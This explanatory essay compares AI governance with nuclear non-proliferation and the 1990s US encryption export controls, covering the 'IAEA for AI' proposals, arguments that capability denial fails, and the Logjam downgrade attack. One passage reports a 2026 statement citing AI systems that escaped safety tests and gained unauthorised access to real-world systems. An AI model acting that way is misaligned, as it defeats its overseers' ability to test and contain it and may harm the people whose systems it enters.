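# The case that advanced AI cannot be governed like nuclear technology because it behaves like software and encryption

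## What does the pessimistic case claim, and who makes it?

The pessimistic case is that governments will not be able to limit the spread of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The scholars and policy analysts who make it think AI spreads like software, because anyone can copy a finished system at almost no cost, an equally good one gets cheaper to build every year, companies and armies everywhere want it, and an inspector has very little to look for. Some compare it with encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s before giving up. The pessimism is about controls that keep a technology out of people's hands, and most of these scholars and analysts are much more hopeful about other kinds of control.

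Nuclear control works mainly through materials. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few states can produce either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology. It also inspects power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons to check that nobody is diverting material to a military programme. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, judge these inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They also credit the agency with helping to reverse illicit programmes, though not North Korea's. They admire the nuclear model but object to borrowing it for AI.

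### What there is to control

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly run the model on huge quantities of text, images or other data, measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. This takes compute, which means both the amount of calculation and the chips that perform it. To train a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, a developer may need hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips, according to the policy researcher Helen Toner in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training produces a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model on far fewer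 chips than training took.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over a network. The developer of such a hosted model can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. In June 2026, after an American export-control decision, Anthropic switched off two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that all users lost access. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can switch off a model published this way. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a set of policy recommendations that favours openness within limits, accepts that developers cannot contain such models after release. Other people can also remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, a short course of further training.

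Governments can also choose between denying a capability and regulating its use. Capability denial aims to stop actors from obtaining a technology at all, as bans on the export of enrichment equipment do. Rules on use govern what actors do with technology they already have. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) takes the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for such rules. Both navies kept their ships and accepted limits on how they operated them near each other. The paper also cites the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither country could have stopped the other from acquiring the means to hack.

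### The call for an "IAEA for AI"

Much of the pessimistic case responds to people who want AI governance to borrow from the nuclear model. The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an agency like the IAEA on a visit to Abu Dhabi in June 2023. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar proposal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the agency as a model.

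The idea has since moved from interviews into diplomacy. In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, according to the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog. Altman repeated the call for an "IAEA for AI" at a summit in New Delhi (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit*). In May 2026, OpenAI backed a global body under American leadership with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want an international agency because they think the technology is too important to leave to a few companies or a few powerful states. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and asked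 UN members to consider a new international body. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread would be hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

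The strength of that reply depends on what the agency would do. The body proposed in the September statement would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. It would not bar any country from having a capable model, so it could still work if models were copied a good deal. It would fail if it could not verify compliance, and probably also if the two countries with most of the world's AI compute stayed out. The pessimistic case is strongest against other proposals that, more like nuclear controls, would restrict who gets advanced chips or model weights.

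Academic work on the comparison is more mixed than the slogans. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. It finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits: software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private firms lead the field, AI moves faster than institutions, and states do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and partly because the radical 1940s plans for international control of the atom make ambitious plans for AI easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they offer little support for copying the IAEA.

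### The premises

Different writers stress different points, but the argument as a whole runs as follows.

1. AI is diffuse. Many companies in many countries build advanced models, and governments build hardly any. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of 51 notable models from firms in 2023, against two from governments.
2. AI is copyable. A trained model is a file, so a theft, a leak or a decision to publish puts the whole capability in new hands. A state that ships reactors or centrifuges across a border has a much harder time going unnoticed.
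3. AI gets cheaper to build at any fixed capability level, that is, any set standard of performance. Toner observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.
4. AI is commercially central. It has uses in nearly every industry, so a government that restricts it pays an economic price.
5. AI is militarily prized. Armed forces want it for intelligence, logistics, maintenance and autonomous systems, and the underlying technology is much the same as the one that businesses buy.
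6. AI is hard to verify. Plutonium and enriched uranium give off measurable signatures, and inspectors can find tiny traces of them. Weights and code offer an inspector nothing comparable.

Therefore control of the nuclear kind, which works by denying the capability, will fail.

The premises support different parts of the case. An actor can get a capable model by obtaining someone else's weights or by training its own. Because weights can be copied, theft and sharing are hard to prevent. Diffusion and falling costs make independent development hard to prevent, even if no weights ever leak. The commercial and military premises give reasons why governments would not accept the sacrifices needed to deny others access, even where denial was feasible. Verification matters because a government willing to hold back would still want evidence that its rivals were doing the same.

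The list rests on an unstated assumption that AI has no excludable input. An excludable input is something a technology requires and that those who hold it can withhold from others, such as enriched uranium for the bomb. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but the pessimists disagree about them. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute and so limit who builds cutting-edge models. They think control fails once a model exists and people can copy it. If they are right, diffusion and falling costs matter less at the frontier, and the pessimistic argument depends much more on copying.

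### How much follows?

People who accept all six premises still draw conclusions of very different strength. The strongest is that no control is possible. A more moderate one is that capability denial fails but rules on use can work. The weakest is that denial delays access to the capability but cannot prevent it.

Almost no prominent figure argues without qualification that AI cannot be controlled. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes closest. In *Containment for AI*, he says AI will inevitably spread as the hand axe and the printing press did. He calls nuclear weapons only "a very partial and uneasy exception" to this pattern, because thousands of warheads remain in service, states keep trying to build more, and there is a long record of near-accidents. Yet he also wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported. Mitcham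 and Fuchs, who reviewed his book *The Coming Wave*, found that three-quarters of it argues that containment is not possible, with regular reminders that it must be. Toner attributes a blunter version of the case to many open-source advocates, who think it enough to say that restrictions would be draconian and would not work. The claim that no control is possible is literally false. The shutdown of June 2026 cut off every user's access to two frontier models, and it required only that the weights were on the developer's own servers.

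Afina and Lewis hold the moderate view. They call AI "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" because it is intangible, general in purpose and increasingly open, whereas bomb-makers face physical bottlenecks. In 2023 they also argued that fear of a demonstrated danger had driven states to accept nuclear controls, and that there was not yet hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That argument is now weaker, because the September 2026 statement, by Stanciuc's account, refers to AI systems that have escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. These incidents are far less serious than Hiroshima, but governments can now cite them as well as forecasts.

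In place of nuclear controls, Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases with audits and risk assessments, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They also suggest either a scientific panel like the one on climate change or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, which already sets and revises technical rules. The FDA model is in some tension with moving away from nuclear controls, because it also relies on denial, though only temporarily. A drug regulator has power because it can keep a product off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe. This requires a company the regulator can find, so the approach suits hosted models but cannot reach a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

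Horowitz and Kahn (2025), two American defence-policy scholars, give the fullest statement of the moderate view in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers. They base their argument on three differences between AI and nuclear technology.

One difference is that AI has a much wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Fission has a single dominant geopolitical use, the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is useful almost everywhere, and Horowitz and Kahn expect even most of its military uses to be outside weapons, in areas such as decision support. They conclude that a regime designed for a weapon would target the wrong risks and neglect the economic stakes.

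Their next difference is excludability, the ability to keep others from obtaining something. They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that others cannot get elsewhere. Uranium and plutonium meet that test, but in their judgement chips do not, because smugglers already move them, Chinese firms can eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Export controls on chips then give the controlling country "a window of time", and the useful question is how to use it.

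The last difference is in strategic value. A state either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states must treat it. AI, like aircraft carriers, engines and electricity, has no such threshold, and its value rises with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a further reason to drop the nuclear model. Without a threshold, a treaty has no obvious line to hold, but denying a rival some access becomes more useful, because a rival that is a year behind is weaker for that year, whereas delay loses most of its point once a state has tested a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn grant that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI binary after all, but they set the possibility aside as ambiguous and unproven. Many supporters of nuclear-style control think it is the main reason to act, and on this point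 the two camps disagree more about the future of the technology than about institutions.

Even so, Horowitz and Kahn do not expect AI to go ungoverned. They point out that laws and institutions already cover almost every field in which people might apply it, from bank loans to weapons testing, and they want to upgrade these. They take as their models the FDA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which manage the safe use of things many states and people already have. They object to an "IAEA for AI" partly because the effort that goes into it does not go into the alternatives.

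### Buying time

Toner gives the clearest version of the most modest conclusion, arguing against a strategy of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium and enrichment needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, governments would only have to monitor large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The monitoring would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner thinks AI develops this way, although nuclear technology did not.

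On this account, denial can provide an adaptation buffer, the time between when people can see a dangerous capability coming and when it is widely available. Society can use that time to repair the computer systems of power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Toner therefore supports modest delays, such as holding back open release of the newest capabilities, and rejects only the hope of making them permanent. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also work to reduce the harm caused by a given spread of capability.

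Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of the delay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they put the gap between frontier and publicly available capability at a few months at most. They argue that governments could widen it only by restricting open-weight models and even access to hosted ones, which would give them ongoing authority over what people may publish. They also think a policy that relies on denying access is brittle, because one breakthrough in cheap training could undo it in a society that had prepared nothing else. They do see some use in giving defenders a head start. Their dispute with Toner is largely over how long the delay is and what a government must do to extend it.

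Toner's version of the argument is also narrower than many others, because it applies only to misuse at a fixed capability level, such as the skill needed to help a novice make a pathogen. Policies aimed at the frontier are different, because only a few actors can assemble the largest clusters at any given time. In Toner's example, chip export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but they are a far more realistic way to reduce the number of actors who can train the most advanced models. Toner also does not extend the argument to the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of bad actors, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people.

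## What happened when governments tried to control encryption?

The attempt to control encryption is a useful test of the pessimistic case because it is over. For more than two decades, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. By the time it lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, foreign companies were selling products about as good as the American ones. But the controls did slow the spread of encryption, and some of the reasons they collapsed do not apply to AI.

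Encryption uses a mathematical procedure, called a cipher, and a secret number, called a key, to make a readable message unreadable. Someone who knows the cipher but lacks the key can try every possible key, so the key's length, counted in bits, limits how secure even a well-designed cipher can be. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, and no computer could try all the 128-bit keys. Much of the American dispute over encryption in the 1990s was about these key lengths.

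### The end of a government monopoly

Until the 1970s, the US Defense Department made and used encryption, and hardly anyone else had a use for it. Then computers and networks gave businesses a reason to protect their data, and academics with government grants invented public-key cryptography, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND.

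Before that invention, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, for example by courier. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the earliest published public-key method, removed that need. The two sides openly agree on a large prime number p and another number g. One side picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p, from which they make their key. An eavesdropper sees both messages but has to find a from gᵃ mod p. This is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it when the prime is large enough. Strangers could now set up a secure connection over an open line, as online shops and their customers need to do.

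The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, feared losing its sources of intelligence. By Vermeer's account, it tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding research on cryptography. It then told an official of the main professional body for electrical engineers that a planned symposium would violate arms-export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began to discuss the problem openly with universities, which led to an agreement on a limited security review of research. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the controls. But it left the basic method in the open literature, where any competent mathematician abroad could read it, so the government could still restrict products but could no longer keep the method itself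 from spreading.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption products were on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, so a company that wanted to sell one abroad usually needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption at home and import it freely. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study of cryptography policy, the two main purposes of the controls were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that their ability to listen in would decline in the long run. The officials in charge were therefore trying to gain time, which is close to what the weakest conclusion in the AI debate holds that denying access to a technology can achieve.

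In 1992 the U.S. government and the software industry agreed that companies could export mass-market programs under lighter rules if the programs' keys were no longer than 40 bits and any public-key exchange used numbers of no more than 512 bits. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, recovered a message that Netscape's browser had protected with a 40-bit key. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on a single machine that cost $83,000.

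The rules were also awkward to apply to software. A customs officer cannot tell a disk with an encryption program on it from any other disk, and one copy abroad can become any number of copies. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing the full text of several strong encryption programs could be exported without a licence, but that a diskette with the same programs could not. The National Research Council also described legal ways round the rules. An American company could sell a product without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which then added the encryption and resold it. The American company RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese scientists who would write new encryption software. Officials responded by claiming authority over products that contained no encryption but were designed to let users add it. The controls were becoming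 more intrusive and less effective, as in Toner's uranium example.

The best-known leak began in 1991, when the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for several years over a possible breach of the export rules and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The investigation may have frightened other programmers, but it could not bring back a program that people all over the world already had.

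### Strong encryption with a spare key

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach, in which people could have strong encryption as long as the government could get the keys. Its Clipper chip was designed to encrypt telephone calls, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of the chip's key. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, the police or an intelligence agency with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and listen to calls. Buying the chip was voluntary, and very few people bought it.

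The administration then used export permission as an incentive. In 1995 it proposed making it easier to export software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved body held copies of the keys. In late 1996 it moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that the new rules let a company export ordinary 56-bit software if it submitted a plan to develop products that let the authorities recover the key.

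Escrow failed because buyers had alternatives. A foreign bank had little reason to choose a product whose keys American authorities might obtain when it could buy one without escrow. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that the policy had damaged even products without escrow. Foreign governments and local competitors often told customers that all American encryption had a back door.

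### Foreign suppliers and domestic customers

Opponents of the controls counted the foreign alternatives to American encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 22 per cent more than a count in December 1997 had found. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES, the 56-bit American standard. One of these ciphers, IDEA, came from Switzerland and had 128-bit keys. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

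The advisory committee's 1998 report, which Hoffman and colleagues reprint, describes Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet-banking market and was expanding into other kinds of electronic commerce. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the export rules had cost American companies sales of much more than encryption.

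A count of products is weak evidence of how many people used them or how well they worked. The National Research Council's committee read brochures and manuals from an earlier round of the same survey and found serious defects in the products. One British product accepted a single character as a key. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were any better. It also cited a January 1996 government study that found no foreign general-purpose software, such as a word processor or a browser, with encryption built in. A determined user could find a foreign encryption program well before an ordinary user was likely to come across one.

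*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey at a time when American and British officials were again asking for back doors. It found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Both surveys give lower bounds, so the drop from 805 foreign products does not mean that strong encryption had become scarcer. The later survey is better evidence of how easily suppliers move. Silent Circle, a secure communications company, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. In the same year the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, abandoned it, and other people continued versions of it in France, Germany and Tanzania. Nobody knows how many products there would have been without export controls, so Schneier and colleagues go too far when they say the 1999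 survey showed that the controls had done nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption.

Demand at home weakened the policy as much as competition abroad did. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and because a separate export version required extra marketing and support, many sold one weak version everywhere. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in American shops, but the version on its website had to meet the export limit, and far more Americans used that one because it was easier to get. The government had long exempted banks on the grounds that the world's financial system needed good protection. As shops, manufacturers and their customers began to make payments online, the same argument applied to them, and a policy that exempted banks but not them became hard to defend.

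Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. A committee of 16 members, 13 of them with security clearances, published its conclusions in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The committee called widespread private use of cryptography "inevitable in the long run" and judged that, on balance, the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. It said export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. The members with clearances added that the classified evidence was not essential to the argument, which made it harder for officials to reply that critics would think differently if they knew the secrets. The committee recommended allowing the export of DES and gradually relaxing the other export controls, but not abolishing them.

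### Code as speech

Meanwhile, a lawsuit over a very short program was moving through the courts. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, its source code (the version of a program that people write and read) and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence for all three, though it later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

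In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in Bernstein's favour by two judges to one. The majority reasoned that the constitutional protection of free speech covers source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. A rule that requires the government's permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts accept only under strict conditions. The export rules failed those conditions because officials had almost unlimited discretion, there was no deadline once an application went to the President, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The government argued that source code is different from other writing because it controls a machine. The majority answered that text does not lose its protection just because it has a function. The dissenting judge objected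 that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and have no interest in reading it.

The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no view on object code, the translated form that a computer runs.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. It ended in 2003, when the judge found that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to Brausch's (2016) summary of the litigation, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET News that the dismissal came only after the government had promised not to enforce parts of the rules. But in a similar suit by the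 law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

The administration announced a much looser policy in September 1999 and put it into effect on 14 January 2000. It is hard to say which pressure was decisive. Bernstein had won in May, committees in both houses of Congress had approved bills to relax the controls (neither went further), and the industry had been complaining for years. The government largely stopped trying to keep encryption out of foreign hands and settled for knowing what companies sold and to whom, though it kept some control. According to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), an official account of American export controls, companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report on exports afterwards. The government could also examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments,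 armed forces and countries of concern.

### The bill arrives in 2015

The most lasting damage came from the weak keys. In the 1990s the designers of SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, included "export-grade" options with weak keys so that American products could comply with export law. When the law changed, many website operators left the options on so that old software would still work.

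In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe Logjam, an attack they had published in 2015. At the start of a secure connection, a browser sends the website's server a list of the encryption methods it accepts, and the server chooses one. An attacker who controls part of the network between them can replace the list with a request for export-grade Diffie-Hellman. The server then replies with a 512-bit prime and its digital signature. Because the signature does not cover the choice of method, the attacker can relabel the reply as an ordinary one, and the browser accepts it. To read the whole exchange, the attacker then only has to solve the discrete logarithm for that prime.

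Most of that calculation depends on the prime, not on the particular connection. Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular on the web were open to the attack, and 92 per cent of those used one of just two primes. After a week of computing on each prime, they could break individual connections in about 70 seconds. Under the 512-bit limit, the NSA had been able to break the encryption and supposedly no one else could. After twenty years of better algorithms and faster computers, a university team could do it too.

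A related flaw called FREAK, which used export-grade keys for a different public-key method, was disclosed in March 2015. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of the secure web servers that browsers trusted were at first vulnerable. The vulnerable browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android. Most operators fixed their servers quickly. Adrian (2016) concludes in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules earlier, because engineers drafted the relevant version of SSL while Bernstein was still in court. These surveys measured how many sites were exposed and do not show how often criminals or spies took advantage. Still, a policy meant to protect American security created a security risk for the whole web, including Americans.

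### What the controls achieved

Even so, the controls had some of the effect that officials wanted. The National Research Council, which favoured relaxing them, found that they had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption around the world. American companies accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, the rules limited what those companies sold abroad, and very few foreign companies offered everyday software with encryption built in. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or operating system and don't look for a separate security program, so a government with authority over the few companies that made those products could influence what most of the world used.

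The size of the effect is uncertain. The committee pointed out that few people used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal, so a general lack of interest must explain part of the slow uptake. But the export rules also weakened the products that Americans bought, so American uptake doesn't show what would have happened without the rules. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), an international survey of encryption policy from a civil-liberties coalition that opposed the controls, called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption". Campaigners had a reason to stress the harm, but they would have had little reason to target a policy that achieved nothing. Vermeer also concludes that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, although motivated users obtained it anyway.

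The controls had the least effect on the most important targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the National Research Council accepted that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable for all practical purposes. Hostile states were also the least likely to respect American software licences. An agency that collects communications in bulk can still gain a great deal when most people don't encrypt, but slowing the public's adoption of encryption does little to help an agency stop one capable adversary.

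The delay also did not work like Toner's adaptation buffer, because encryption is itself a defence. While the controls kept it out of ordinary products, companies and private citizens were more exposed to thieves and foreign spies.

### A cipher and a frontier model

The text of Snuffle takes up fewer than four printed pages. One student wrote it, another programmer could retype it from a book, and any ordinary computer could run it once someone had supplied a standard component. Anyone who knows how a cipher works very nearly has the cipher, which is why the government lost so much of its control when researchers published their methods. But publishing how to train a frontier model does not by itself defeat control, because readers still have to find the money, the data and the chips. The finished weights are billions of numbers or more, too many to print in a textbook and retype, and a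 large model needs expensive hardware even to run.

AI resembles encryption much more closely once a developer publishes a model's weights, and the developer can no more recall them than Zimmermann could recall PGP. The main remaining cost is the hardware to run the model, which is high for the largest models and modest for small ones. Vermeer similarly argues that a system like the nuclear one might suit AI that requires substantial resources and physical equipment, but that policymakers should be wary of copying how the United States governed encryption.

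The effect of foreign competition also depends on how much the product costs to develop. In the 1990s a small company in any of several dozen countries could write a good encryption product. Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model, so a government or a small group of allies has a better chance of controlling the supply. But a single foreign developer that publishes its weights can supply everyone. Ciphers reach a point where they are good enough. A bank with an unbreakable Swiss cipher gains nothing from an American one, so a ban on the American one no longer affects it. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, AI has no such point, and restrictions on the newest models could still matter after older ones have spread everywhere.

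AI users also differ from encryption users. The Clipper chip failed because people who wanted secrecy would not let someone else hold their keys, but many AI users are content with a model on someone else's servers, which made the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026 possible. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for AI, because the judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that people read source code, and nobody reads weights. Courts have not yet settled how the law should treat weights.

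Encryption controls collapsed partly because they were hard to enforce and partly because so many people came to see widespread encryption as good. Only the first reason bears on whether AI can be controlled. A government convinced that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would accept much greater sacrifices than the United States did to read foreign email, and companies and courts might well do the same.

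Some practical lessons still apply to AI despite these differences. Controls on one country's companies work only while customers cannot get something comparable, and about as convenient, elsewhere. Numerical limits go out of date as computers and algorithms improve, as the 40-bit and 512-bit limits did, so a rule that applies to AI models above a certain amount of training compute needs regular revision from the start. When a government makes companies build a weaker version for foreigners, people at home will probably end up using it too, and it may stay in use long after the rule ends. A licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal to a court would avoid the defects that made the American government lose its case against Bernstein in 1999.

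## How do fissile material, the internet and biology compare with AI?

Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which governments can keep under guard, and this is the usual explanation for why so few countries have them. Encryption has no such ingredient. The fissile material is either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a weapons programme has to mine and process uranium, then enrich it to raise that share. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a programme has to irradiate uranium in a reactor and extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. In the early decades both routes required large industrial plants, and both leave radioactive byproducts that can contaminate their surroundings for a long time. Inspectors can therefore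 look for radioactive traces as well as the plants themselves.

Inspectors can also weigh fissile material. The IAEA accounts for it in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about ten tonnes of natural uranium. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these figures determine how often inspectors visit, because nobody should be able to divert a significant quantity between visits.

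The figures are open to dispute. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says an advanced weapons programme can manage with 3.5, so a state might divert enough for a bomb while staying under the official limit. Moore points out that if the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often on a budget that is already too small. But even a disputed unit gives governments a common measure, and a kilogram of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in fifty years as it is today. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, but the amount needed to reach any fixed capability level keeps falling.

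Controlling fissile material mattered more because knowledge of how to build the bomb leaked. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that ideas would leak from an AI project at a similar rate, even with security as tight as at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory. According to Vermeer, efforts to stop the spread of the bomb came to focus on physical things that governments could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

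### The nuclear forecasts

Nuclear weapons once inspired much the same pessimism as AI does now. President Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March that he was haunted by the feeling that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970. He thought a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and a tenth, South Africa, built six bombs and later dismantled them.

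Kennedy made the forecast when answering a question about talks on a nuclear test ban, and he qualified it with "unless we are successful". He was partly arguing for a treaty, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a limited one that August. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's figures to a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973. China and Israel had built it by then, and India and South Africa did so later, but Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never did.

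Some officials were less gloomy at the time. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), which the American intelligence agencies finished three months after Kennedy spoke, forecast no widespread proliferation within ten years, even though it listed eight countries with the means to build nuclear weapons. Only China had started. Natural uranium, once scarce and tightly controlled, had become much easier to get, and the estimate put the cost of a minimal programme, up to the first explosion, at $140 million to $180 million. It judged that Sweden could test a device two or three years after deciding to, Italy and Japan after five or six, and Canada, which never decided to, after only one or two. The analysts correctly expected differences in political determination to matter more than differences in wealth or technical skill.

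The worst forecasts of nuclear proliferation assumed that countries able to build the bomb intended to build it. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity adviser Longview Philanthropy, gives an example in the magazine Asterisk. He quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted doing so. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised the American government after China's first test, warned that a decision by India or Japan to build nuclear weapons would probably set off a chain reaction. India exploded a device in 1974, and by Robichaud's account the CIA soon listed ten more countries that might follow. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons.

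### Scarcity and choice

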